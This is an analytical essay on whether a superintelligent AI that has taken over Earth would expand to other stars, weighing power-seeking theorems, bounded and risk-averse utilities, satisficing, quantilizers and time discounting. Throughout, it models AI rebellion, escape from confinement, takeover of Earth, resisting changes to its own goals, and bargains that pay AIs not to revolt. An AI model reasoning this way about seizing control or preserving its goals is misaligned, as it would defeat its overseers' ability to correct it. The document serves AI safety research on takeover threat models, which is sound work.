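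*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* (2025), on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives their current version of the argument. They write that an AI need not choose between Earth's resources and those elsewhere, because it can have both. They compare humans, who have plenty of land but still destroy chimpanzee habitat, mostly because they want the timber and the space. Sparing Earth would require the AI to give up only a small amount of resources, but it would still need some positive reason to do so. Even an AI content with a few solar systems would begin its work on Earth, and could make the planet uninhabitable by taking the nearest material first.

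Having one resource is no reason to turn down another, which is a good reply to Tipler. But each acquisition still has to gain the AI more than it uses up, so an AI that has taken Earth won't necessarily take the stars as well. Earth's resources are available at once because the AI is already there. Reaching another star would take decades at least and require machinery that the AI can't supervise closely. An AI could take everything in the solar system and still decide, without inconsistency, not to go to the next star.

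Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely, since one open-ended goal among many is enough to make more resources useful. They add that a goal the AI can never be certain it has achieved would have the same effect. The first half of premise 3 is therefore easy to satisfy, but the second half, about cost, still needs checking.

### From useful to worth doing

Arbital makes the same distinction with a trip to San Francisco. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you there, so buying it is more useful than doing nothing, but you wouldn't buy it if you could get one for $400. Similarly, to show that an AI would acquire more resources, we have to show that no plan without them is better, not just that they help. Arbital gives a sufficient condition for an AI to use every joule available, which is that for each plan there is another that uses one more joule and has higher expected utility, even after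 accounting for what it takes to obtain that joule.

A little algebra shows why this condition is easier to meet than it looks. Let c be the resources a launch uses up, g the resources it yields if it succeeds, and p its chance of success. Let V be the value to the AI of one more unit of resources. If c and g are small compared with what the AI already has, launching is better when

p × g × V > c × V.

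V cancels. As long as it is above zero, the AI should launch whenever p × g > c, whether it wants paperclips or decimals of pi. Diminishing returns make the extra resources less valuable, but they make the resources spent on the launch less valuable too. This is probably the best support for Bostrom's view that expansion could continue under steeply declining returns. (The first few stars would multiply what the AI has, so the formula is only rough for them.)

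Expanding to other stars could yield far more energy than the launches use. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes takes as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 8 microseconds. If only one probe in a billion reached a star like the Sun and put its light to use, that star would need only about two hours to supply the energy used in all billion launches. For a goal that the AI can pursue anywhere, it's hard to see how the energy needed for launches could be a strong enough reason not to expand.

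The cancellation works only if the AI pays in the same resources that it gains. Suppose a launch also carries a cost k that doesn't shrink as the AI grows richer, such as a risk that its distant machines turn against it. The condition becomes

p × g × V > c × V + k.

If V falls far enough as the AI acquires more, k eventually outweighs it. An AI that is almost certain of success would not accept a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything for a star that improved its chances by one in a trillion. A paperclip maximizer's V doesn't fall, because the trillionth star can be turned into as many paperclips as the first, so it could tolerate much larger risks. The button-presser might stop acquiring resources quite early. The usefulness of more resources is therefore a strong reason to think they are worth acquiring when they always advance the goal further, but a much weaker one when the goal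 is already nearly secure.

The argument does not apply to a few kinds of AI. One has goals that it can complete with limited effort in a limited region, and is also penalized for its wider effects. Arbital accepts that such an AI would probably acquire only the minimum it needed, but says it must have both features, because without the penalty it might still gather resources to make more certain that a task was finished. Another kind would rather leave other regions as they are than use their resources. A final goal might also forbid the technology needed for expansion. Bostrom lists this among the reasons a superintelligence without rivals might never develop a particular capability, along with concern for its internal stability and an earlier binding promise.

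An AI might also fall outside premise 1 because it doesn't look for the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Herbert Simon's idea of an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold. Such an AI could stay near Earth, but they point out that building a powerful maximizer to do the work would also pass the threshold. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies have little commercial reason to build a lazy AI, and that nobody knows how to keep it lazy as it becomes superintelligent.

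These exceptions are all coherent, so the argument applies to almost any goal rather than every goal. The share of goals it excludes depends on how one counts possible goals, which researchers later tried to make precise with theorems about randomly chosen goals.

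## What the formal results on power-seeking show

Suppose an AI that controls the solar system must either dismantle its launchers, so that it can never leave, or keep them. If it keeps them, it can leave them unused, settle the Milky Way, or settle other galaxies as well. Nobody knows the AI's goals, and it could rank these four futures in any of 24 orders. Each future comes first in six of them.

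| Best future by the AI's goals | Orders | Keeps its launchers | Expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle the launchers | 6 | No | No |
| Keep them but never use them | 6 | Yes | No |
| Settle the Milky Way | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Settle other galaxies too | 6 | Yes | Yes |

The AI keeps its launchers under 18 of the 24 orders because three of the four futures require them, but it expands under only 12.

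### From one tree to a theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of the three-to-one count in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible weighted total of rewards.

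The theorem applies when one branch leads to a set of end states that, after some renaming, includes all those on the other branch, and no other route leads to either set. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of the possible rearrangements then favour the larger branch as the smaller one. This version assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so nothing it gains or loses along the way counts.

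In many such models, shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can earn from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each future in the table has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, an AI that has dismantled its launchers has a power of ½, the average of one draw, while an AI that has kept them has a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three draws.

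Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that an agent need not be optimal to tend to seek power. Its decision procedure only has to be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. If every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n variants of its own that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. This result covers a program that always picks the outcome it ranks highest, and much cruder programs, but not one that does the same thing whatever its settings.

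The main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can end on far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. A program that could reach any of these screens would leave under nearly all rearrangements of the rewards. DQN, an early learning algorithm for Atari games, explores too poorly to get out of the room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. Similarly, a change of goals could lead an AI to expand into space only if it were able to build working probes.

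The result also depends on what the rewards are attached to. The player has five possible first moves, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine that only climbing down a ladder avoids death. If the rewards are for the moves themselves, the count is four to one against climbing down, but if they are for the final outcome, most rearrangements of the rewards favour it. So an AI that valued a particular activity, such as continuing a calculation, might not behave as we would expect from counting possible futures.

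### How the count changes with the tree

The share of possible goals that favour leaving the solar system depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. The table below assumes that the AI can reach any outcome with certainty and that each is equally likely to be its favourite.

| How one draws the choice | Local outcomes | Outcomes with expansion | Goals that favour expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
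| Stay or go | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The four futures above | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Ten uses of the solar system, two ways to expand | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Ten possible arrangements of each of four star systems | 10 | 9,990 | 99.9% |

In the last row, one of the ten arrangements of each foreign system is to leave it untouched, so only 10 of the 10,000 combinations are local. This row is the closest match to the video game, and probably to the real universe, where more matter means vastly more possible arrangements. But here the AI leaves because it most prefers some arrangement of distant stars, not because it needs resources. Almost every way of rearranging a goal about the solar system would turn it into a goal about distant stars. The 99.9% therefore comes mostly from assuming that the AI cares how distant stars are arranged.

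Even then, the count doesn't measure how strongly a goal favours expansion. Suppose a goal assigns an independent random reward between 0 and 1 to each of a thousand local outcomes and a million distant ones. The best outcome is distant for 99.9% of such goals, but the best local outcome already has an average reward of about 0.999, so expanding adds very little. If expanding carried a 1% risk of ending with zero reward and staying carried none, fewer than one in 23,000 of these goals would favour expansion.

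This reversal depends on rewards being capped at 1. If they instead follow an exponential distribution, which has no cap, the best distant outcome is on average nearly twice as good as the best local one, and a 1% risk is rarely a reason to stay. The theorem applies to both distributions but does not include the risk that makes their results differ.

### Keeping the ability to leave

An AI could hardly recall a fleet of self-replicating probes, but if it waits, it can still launch them later. Waiting therefore lets it bring about anything it could by launching now, except in galaxies that go out of reach in the meantime. Apart from that loss, it has at least as much power if it waits, by Turner and colleagues' definition. The theorems therefore give an AI a reason to keep its launchers, but not to use them now.

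An AI whose goals required other stars would still have to launch eventually, because power in this sense is useful only for getting what the AI wants. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to three end states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. With random rewards, the move that keeps all three open gives the agent more power (¾ against ⅔), but the direct move is optimal two-thirds of the time. An AI that already knew it wanted something in the solar system would have little use for extra options elsewhere.

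Some launches could keep options open, though. A probe that secured a distant galaxy and waited for orders would preserve choices that the expansion of space might otherwise remove. This works only if orders can still reach the probe and it obeys them. A probe that began converting the galaxy's stars on arrival would use up many of those choices.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but often gives no prediction, because no relevant notion of power ranks the available options. This may be true of launching and waiting, since an AI with colonies can act in places that a local one can't yet reach, while a local AI has more of its resources uncommitted. According to the paper, predictions should be better for agents with a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI without rivals might have that chance, but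 it could keep it for a long time without launching anything.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes an ideally rational superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. The expected value she places on a world is the same for every possible world, she is as likely to value a world above that expectation as below it by the same amount, and how much she values one world gives no information about how much she values the others.

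Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. If she can only launch probes or stay, she is equally likely to prefer either, however many resources the probes might secure. Gallow also lets her care about acts themselves as well as their results. For instance, she might want to calculate pi without interrupting the work. He is sceptical of the reply that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and nobody knows what Sia wants. Launches would use little of the Sun's energy, but that makes their drawbacks small only for an AI that measures drawbacks in energy.

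With three or more acts, or a series of decisions, he finds three biases.

One bias Gallow derives, by assuming that Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, is towards acts that leave less to chance. When an act could lead to many different worlds, the good and bad outcomes tend to average out, so the act is less likely to be her favourite. Suppose staying has one certain outcome, while each of two probe designs has 100 equally likely outcomes. On Gallow's assumptions, Sia stays about 48% of the time and picks each design about 26% of the time. Staying is the most likely single act, but she still launches a probe about 52% of the time. It isn't obvious that launching would leave more to chance in this sense, since an AI that stayed local wouldn't control what happened elsewhere.

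Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose freely between two futures, or change them in a way that commits her to a third. If each future is equally likely to be best by her present desires, she keeps them two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler reject goal preservation as a requirement of rationality in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal one has. This is plausible if rationality only requires taking the means to whatever one wants at the time. But an AI that judges plans by its present goals, as in the standard expected utility model, would count the damage to those goals as a reason against changing them.

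The argument that an AI could drop its goals without being irrational doesn't affect the case for acquiring resources. It would matter more to how long expansion lasted. Such an AI might drop the goals behind its expansion long before its probes had crossed the galaxy, though probes that still had those goals would keep going.

The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose, similarly, that she gets one chance to launch each century for ten centuries, and launching ends the game. She has eleven possible plans, one for launching in each century and one for never launching. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance that she ever launches is 91%, but the chance that she launches at the first opportunity is 9%. With a thousand opportunities,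 the chance that she ever launches rises to 99.9%, even though only the number of opportunities has changed.

Gallow distinguishes wanting more choices from wanting to survive. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers her the same choice again if she lives. All else equal, she will probably play, because more plans begin with playing. A risky launch might attract her for the same reason.

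He concludes that the biases are too weak to make catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence. They might make an act likelier than its alternatives without making it likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but 500,000,000 is still a poor guess at what someone will say. The biases also depend on the decision Sia faces, and more careful accounts of real decisions could point either way. His argument is about human extinction, but a slight bias towards launching likewise wouldn't be enough to predict that an AI would launch.

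### Random goals and trained goals

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are random. Thorstad, another philosopher, questions whether results about random desires apply to real systems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he criticised the theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contains three objections to Turner and colleagues' work.

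He first argues that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower humanity. The theorems might explain why an AI that was already trying to take over would resist being switched off, but they don't establish that an AI would try to take over. The same objection applies to expansion, since an AI could protect itself thoroughly without leaving the solar system.

Thorstad also describes a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If real agents would enter, developers could use Dreamland to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because they would see all those states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

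A Dreamland in the solar system would not need much material. 300 bits of computer memory have about 2×10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The material of a second star would allow an even larger Dreamland, but that would only matter to an AI that cared about the differences between those states.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Because he could commit many other crimes against her, most rearrangements of his preferences favour some crime, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a criminal. Neither his upbringing nor an AI's training picks preferences at random.

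Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count every rearrangement equally, even though some are more likely in practice and designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different training rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals, so that most choices of reward would produce power-seeking. They also caution that an agent need not adopt its training reward as its goal. Even if their speculation is right, developers don't choose rewards at random.

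A small departure from equal weighting can cancel a small majority. In the tree at the start of this section, 18 orders favour keeping the launchers and 6 favour dismantling them. If training made each of those 6 three times as likely as each of the others, the majority would disappear. Cancelling a majority of 999 to one would take a factor of 999, and training routinely has a much larger effect than that. For example, it produces chess programs that play well, although a program with randomly chosen preferences among moves would almost never do so.

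Thorstad is also optimistic that a superintelligence would learn enough about morality to avoid disaster, but that hope has already failed if an AI has taken over Earth with unintended goals. The AI's goals might still be related to its training. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys but came to want the keys themselves, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another agent, which had to minimize the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Both failures came from training rather than from a random draw of goals. A superintelligence that wanted ever more keys would gain from reaching other stars, while one that wanted to see no dry tomatoes might only need to keep its view blocked.

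The formal results support only the conclusion that an AI with unknown goals would have some reason to keep its ability to leave the solar system. Predicting that it would actually leave requires separate arguments that its training would probably give it goals that reaching other stars could advance, and that the gain would justify the risks and the wait.

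## Goals that few resources would satisfy

An AI that wanted only ten paperclips would have little obvious use for another star's resources. Writers on AI safety have proposed several ways to give an AI such limited goals, with quite different consequences for expansion.

- Fixed target. The AI wants a finite result, such as ten paperclips, and gains nothing from exceeding it.
- Bounded utility. The AI's utility can approach a ceiling but never pass it.
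- Diminishing returns. Each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, though the total may still grow forever.
- Satisficing. The AI accepts any plan that is good enough, whatever its goals are.
- Limited effort or impact. The AI counts its own exertions, or its side effects on the world, as a cost.

Whether an AI would stay at home depends on whether its goal is satiable, meaning that a modest amount of resources would fulfil it completely or almost completely. Diminishing returns alone would not keep an AI at home. If its utility is the logarithm of its resources, every doubling adds the same amount of utility, and by Ord's figures an AI with only the Sun's power could double its power another 66 times. An upper limit on utility may not keep it at home either, because getting near that limit could take several galaxies.

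### Goals with a cap

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon made a case for satiable AIs. She imagined a confined AI that can either cooperate for a reward or try to escape, which it expects would give it an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being shut down. To see when such an AI would take the reward, she considered AIs whose utility is the number of copies of some genome, up to a cap of n copies.

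Suppose an AI wants n copies of something and no more. If n is small, the AI would rather have a guaranteed trillionth of the universe than a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough for n copies. If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, it prefers the gamble. A small n would also give it little reason to travel. A trillion copies of a human-sized genome weigh about three grams, and 10³⁰ copies weigh about as much as an asteroid 14 kilometres across.

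Salamon concludes that if the cap were raised far beyond what the universe can hold, the AI would stake everything on exotic physics. Suppose it sees one chance in 10²⁰ that unknown physics, such as a usable wormhole, would let it make 10²⁰⁰ copies. That chance gives an expected 10¹⁸⁰ copies, whereas all the ordinary matter within reach would make fewer than 10⁷⁰. She adds that the AI might still be fairly averse to risking what it had, since a universe's worth of equipment wouldn't make its experiments proportionally better.

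Such an AI could start its experiments at home, but it would probably leave eventually. If equipment built from another star's resources raised the chance of a breakthrough by even one part in 10¹⁰⁰, the AI would value using the star that way more than turning the whole reachable universe into genomes. A cap therefore limits how many resources an AI wants only if the AI is confident that it can reach the cap by ordinary means.

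### The price of cooperation

Salamon's interest was in trade. An AI that a small share of the universe would satisfy might accept that share rather than fight for everything. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, works out what such a deal might cost. It proposes that companies train AIs to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

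where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Utility starts at 0 and can never reach 1.

Take α = 0.01. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it almost unlimited wealth, with a utility of practically 1, and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects a 51% chance that people pay it x dollars and a 49% chance that they break their promise. It cooperates when

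0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

which simplifies to x > 100 × ln 51, or about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of roughly ten cents a day is worth that much. An AI with α ten thousand times smaller would want about $3.9 million.

The deal works only because the AI thinks people are slightly more likely to pay (51%) than its rebellion is to succeed (50%). If it thought the two equally likely, no ordinary payment would be enough, because even a very large one would have a utility below the 1 it assigns to a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be in this position, and hopes to make deals with weaker systems first and have them help align the stronger ones. Salamon recognizes the same limit and notes that a deal also requires people to be able to keep their promises.

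### After the AI has control

Whether a satiable AI would rebel is a separate question from whether it would expand once in control. Under Forethought's terms, the AI refuses to rebel because it could lose a payment that already gives it most of the utility it can have. Once it controls Earth, it has no such payment to lose. If it sends out a probe, it risks only losing the probe and facing any new dangers the probe creates.

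We could infer something about an AI's goals from its takeover only if the attempt had been risky. An AI that tried with a 50% chance of success probably wanted far more than anyone could offer it, whereas a superintelligence certain of success might have taken over for a gain equivalent to a few hundred dollars.

To see what a satiable AI would do next, rewrite the utility function as

u = 1 − e^(−R/R₀),

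where R is the AI's resources and R₀ (equal to 1/α) is the scale on which they lose their value. Suppose the solar system is worth 20R₀. The AI's utility is then 1 − e^(−20), which falls short of the ceiling by 2.06×10⁻⁹. A second star like the Sun would close almost the whole gap, so it is worth about two billionths of what the AI already has.

That makes the star sound worthless, but the material for the probe is worth very little too. Let the launch use up resources c, with a probability p of gaining another 20R₀. Launching is better when

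p > 1 − e^(−c/R₀),

to a very close approximation. The table compares this AI with one whose utility is simply proportional to its resources. The last row assumes that the solar system's resources are the Sun's output over its remaining five billion years or so.

| Share of the solar system used by the launch | Lowest acceptable chance, proportional utility | Lowest acceptable chance, bounded utility |
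|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| One millionth | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| One of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes | 5×10⁻²³ | 10⁻²¹ |

The bounded AI is much more cautious about launches that use a lot of resources. It would require the same 18% chance of success if the reward were a million stars instead of one, because the first star would give it nearly everything it has left to gain. But both AIs would launch a realistic probe at almost any odds.

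The condition does not include R. Forethought emphasizes this because it means that an AI would not become bolder as it grew richer. But it also means that having plenty doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to stop. The rule of thumb p × g > c, where g is the gain from success, works for this AI only when the cost and the gain are both small compared with R₀, which may be far less than the AI owns.

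Forethought's numbers give an R₀ of only $100. Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe needs 12.5 gigawatt-hours to reach 1% of light speed, which would cost $1.25 million, or 12,500R₀, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The AI would launch the probe only if the chance of failure were below e^(−12,500), so in practice it would not launch the probe to gain resources. The AI with the smaller α has an R₀ of $1 million and would launch if the chance of success were above 71%. Dollars mean little to an AI that owns the solar system, but the comparison shows that the decision depends heavily on R₀, which developers could at best set roughly.

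### What decides a nearly indifferent AI

The amounts of utility in this calculation are so small that almost any other consideration would outweigh them. If launching brought the AI with resources of 20R₀ a one-in-a-million risk of ruin, perhaps because its own copies might turn on it, the expected loss would be about 10⁻⁶. That is nearly 500 times the most it could gain from the star's resources, so the AI would stay where it is.

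Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would destroy everything in the solar system but spare a settlement elsewhere. A settlement that was sure to succeed would add about 10⁻⁶ to the AI's expected utility. Even at a 10% chance of success, the benefit is about 50 times the value of the second star's resources, so the AI would try to establish one. It would do so to have a backup rather than to gain resources, and one or two settlements might be enough.

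A designer could also penalize the AI for acting. A penalty of 10⁻⁸ in utility for each launch is five times the value of the second star's resources. If the penalty were in joules instead, and those joules counted like any other resources the AI used up, it would only increase c. Even a thousandfold increase would hardly matter for a probe that needs few resources. The penalty has to be in utility and larger than the value of the backup, so 10⁻⁸ would not be enough in the example above.

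An AI that needs very little of what it likes could still expand a long way to prevent what it dislikes. Forethought's function has a ceiling but no floor, so an AI that dislikes something can have very large negative utility. In one of Forethought's examples, the AI scores the world by the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, with α = 0.01. It would turn down a near-certainty of arbitrarily many blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. At home, it could offset a few thousand red paperclips by making as many blue ones, but it could not offset a galaxy full of them. If it thought such a galaxy at all likely, it might expand to prevent it.

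### One goal that stays hungry

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI has one utility function with one ceiling. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with many goals would want more resources if even one of those goals were open-ended. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of people, who stop wanting oxygen once they have enough to breathe but would mostly keep improving the world as long as it was easy.

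The insatiable part of a goal can be very weak and still outweigh the rest. Suppose the bounded utility above also included a term worth 10⁻¹⁵ for each star the AI controls. A second star would add almost nothing through this term, but the Milky Way, whose starlight equals that of about 100 billion Suns, would add 10⁻⁴, about 50,000 times the gap that remained under the ceiling. On Ord's figures, everything within reach would add about 100,000, making the original goal insignificant by comparison.

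This result depends on the term being unbounded. If the extra preference were also bounded and could never add more than 10⁻¹⁵ in total, a one-in-a-trillion risk to everything else would be enough reason to stay. An unsatisfied preference leads an AI to take all the universe's remaining resources only if nothing else it cares about weighs against doing so, and a messy set of goals could include aversions that do.

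Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is hard to satisfy. If each goal independently had a 99% chance of being satiable, an AI with 100 goals would have a 37% chance that all of them were, and an AI with 1,000 goals would have a 0.004% chance. The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the goals are independent, because the same training shapes all of them.

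Forethought is relying on roughly this. Its function applies to total resources, not to any particular thing, such as paperclips. Resources can become almost anything an AI wants, so Forethought conjectures that training an AI to be risk-averse about them would limit how it valued whatever goals it ended up with. Such an overall ceiling would hold even if some of the AI's individual goals were open-ended. Forethought reports that in its early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to choices with astronomically high stakes, but those choices were necessarily hypothetical because no experiment can offer a model real stakes that large.

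The problem of mixed goals also arises in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a proposal that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published in March 2026. Some unintended preferences may take very few resources to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score from the program that grades its work. Mallen suggests that developers give it the score, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

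To find out how large a reward would satisfy the AI, developers would offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble. The gamble would give it a 99% chance of whatever it most wanted that needed few resources, and a neutral outcome otherwise. Developers would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent. The AI would then be getting about 99% of what it could hope for, so a takeover would be worth attempting only if it were almost certain to succeed. When Mallen tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences.

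Mallen says the plan could fail if the AI also has preferences that are hard to satisfy, is very confident of taking over, or doesn't believe that developers will keep giving it what they promised. He doesn't expect the method to work for systems vastly more powerful than humanity. He also warns that satisfying the preferences that take few resources could make an AI more dangerous. If an AI's preferences are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious, fully satisfying the easy ones leaves the ambitious ones driving most of its behavior, apart from its strong wish to keep what developers give it.

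An AI that took over Earth could give itself all the high scores it wanted with a tiny part of the planet's computers. Only its remaining preferences would then affect whether it left. So even if most of an AI's motives could be fully satisfied, we couldn't infer much about whether it would expand.

### Making sure

A goal with a fixed target can also be hard to satisfy because the AI may never be certain it has succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, another part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, illustrates one of his arguments with an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the AI seems to have made them, becoming more certain that there are ten always has a higher expected utility than stopping, because it could have miscounted or its memory could be false. Bostrom therefore expects even a self-limiting goal to lead to an endless build-up of infrastructure. Yudkowsky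 and Soares make the same argument about an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could spend more energy on checking the colour and on defending the car against anyone who might paint it blue.

The AI could probably always become a little more certain, but it's less clear that a second star would help. Suppose each inspection of the paperclips has one chance in a thousand of missing a mistake. Ten independent inspections would have a 10⁻³⁰ chance of all missing it, and the AI could do them on a desk. The inspections could still share faults, such as a corrupted memory or a flaw in how the AI understands counting. Another trillion inspectors built to the same design would have the same faults. Only a new kind of test would reduce the remaining doubt, and few such tests would need a star.

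The argument therefore supports the claim that an AI might use up Earth much more strongly than the claim that it would cross interstellar space. It still lends some support to interstellar travel, since a launch takes so few resources that even a minuscule chance of a useful new test could justify one. But a one-in-a-trillion risk from the launch would outweigh an improvement of one in 10³⁰.

### Good enough plans

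A satisficer takes the first plan it finds that is good enough, so it would ignore the last two billionths of utility. If its threshold were 0.999, a plan to stay in the solar system would easily meet it.

Settling the galaxy would also satisfy a goal that needs few resources. A satisficer has no preference between two plans that are both good enough, so its choice depends on the order in which it considers them. It would stay local if it searched from the smallest plans upwards, but it might expand if it copied a plan from a library of ambitious space projects. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers satisficing, so an AI that accepts good enough plans can still favour staying or expanding, depending on which offers more of them.

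Giving the target an upper limit would remove some of this freedom. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected total within a range. Satisficing is the special case in which the top of the range is the best possible result. If the range applied to the amount of machinery in existence and had a low upper limit, launching a self-replicating probe would be a serious mistake for the agent, because the probe's descendants would exceed that limit. However, because the target is an average, a small chance of an enormous total could satisfy it as well as a guaranteed modest total.

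A quantilizer picks at random from the better plans instead of choosing the best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it as starting with a base distribution, which gives each plan's probability in an ordinary draw. It then ranks the plans by expected utility and draws from the top fraction q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is probably safe even if nobody can tell which one is rotten.

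If an AI draws its plan from the top fraction q of a base distribution, a plan with probability b in that distribution has at most a b/q chance of being chosen. For example, if one plan in a million launches self-replicating probes and the AI draws from the top 1%, the chance that it launches them is at most one in 10,000. The ranking doesn't reflect how much better one plan is than another, so a gain of two billionths could put a launch in the top 1%, as could a huge gain.

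A one-in-10,000 chance of a launch is small for a single decision, but the risk grows with repeated decisions. If the AI drew a new plan every year and the chance were at its maximum each time, it would be more likely than not to have launched within 7,000 years. Since nobody can recall a self-replicating fleet, one launch could be enough for the AI to expand through the cosmos. A quantilizer would be more likely to stay local if it made one long-term plan and kept to it, or if its base distribution contained no launches.

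*Embedded Agency* raises the further difficulty of choosing an acceptable level of risk or estimating the expected error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that developers would want such agents anyway, because optimizing less hard restricts all of an agent's planning and would significantly reduce its performance.

Taking over Earth is an extreme plan. If a quantilizer did it, then probably either such plans were not very rare in its base distribution, or it chose from a very small top fraction of that distribution. In either case, its method of choosing plans might not keep it from launching probes.

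## Time discounting and short horizons

Even an AI with a goal it could never fully satisfy might stay in the solar system if it gave little weight to delayed gains. A probe traveling at half the speed of light would take 20 years to reach a star ten light years away and about five million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy.

- Exponential discounting. The weight on an outcome t years away is e^(−δt), where δ is the discount rate. It falls by the same proportion every year.
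- Hyperbolic discounting. The weight is 1/(1 + κt), where κ sets how steeply it falls at first. The yearly fall gets smaller as the delay gets longer.
- Myopia. Outcomes count fully up to some horizon and not at all beyond it.

| Delay | Exponential, halving every 10 years | Hyperbolic, κ = 1 per year | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.93 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 years | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
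| 100 years | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 million years | 10^(−150,000) | 2×10⁻⁷ | 0 |

The hyperbolic AI is less patient than the exponential one over 20 years and vastly more patient over five million.

### Exponential decay against cubic growth

PhilGoetz (2011), in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that an exponential discounter has no reason to settle space. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume an AI controls can grow only as the cube of time, and exponential decay eventually overwhelms any power of time. Suppose the AI holds kt³ stars after t years and benefits each year in proportion to the number it holds. The discounted total is

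∫₀^∞ kt³ e^(−δt) dt = 6k/δ⁴,

which is finite however long the expansion goes on.

PhilGoetz modeled the Milky Way as flat, so the number of stars within reach grows roughly as the square of time. He took his discount rate from investment returns that double money about every ten years, and concluded that a rational agent discounting at this rate need not even consider leaving its planet. He accepted that this conclusion would fail if physics somehow allowed exponential growth, for instance by creating new universes.

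The finite total doesn't imply staying at home, because the value of staying at home is finite too. One star held forever is worth 1/δ. Near the Sun there is about one star for every 250 cubic light years, so at light speed k is about 0.017 if every star counts equally. Expansion then adds 6k/δ³ times the value of the home star, or about 300 times at PhilGoetz's rate of δ = 0.069.

About 99% of this value comes from the first 145 years. But the remaining 1% is worth three times as much as the Sun, far more than the launches would use up. At a tenth of light speed, expansion would add very roughly 30% to the value of the home star.

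PhilGoetz also got one of his main figures backwards, putting about 97% of the total value in the first ten years when a commenter's formula gives 3%. His other example is sounder. If an AI thinks 100 times faster than a person and discounts according to the time it experiences, its discount rate per calendar year is 100 times as high. It would then multiply the value of a star 8.5 years away by about 3×10⁻²⁶, making that value too low to justify even one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes.

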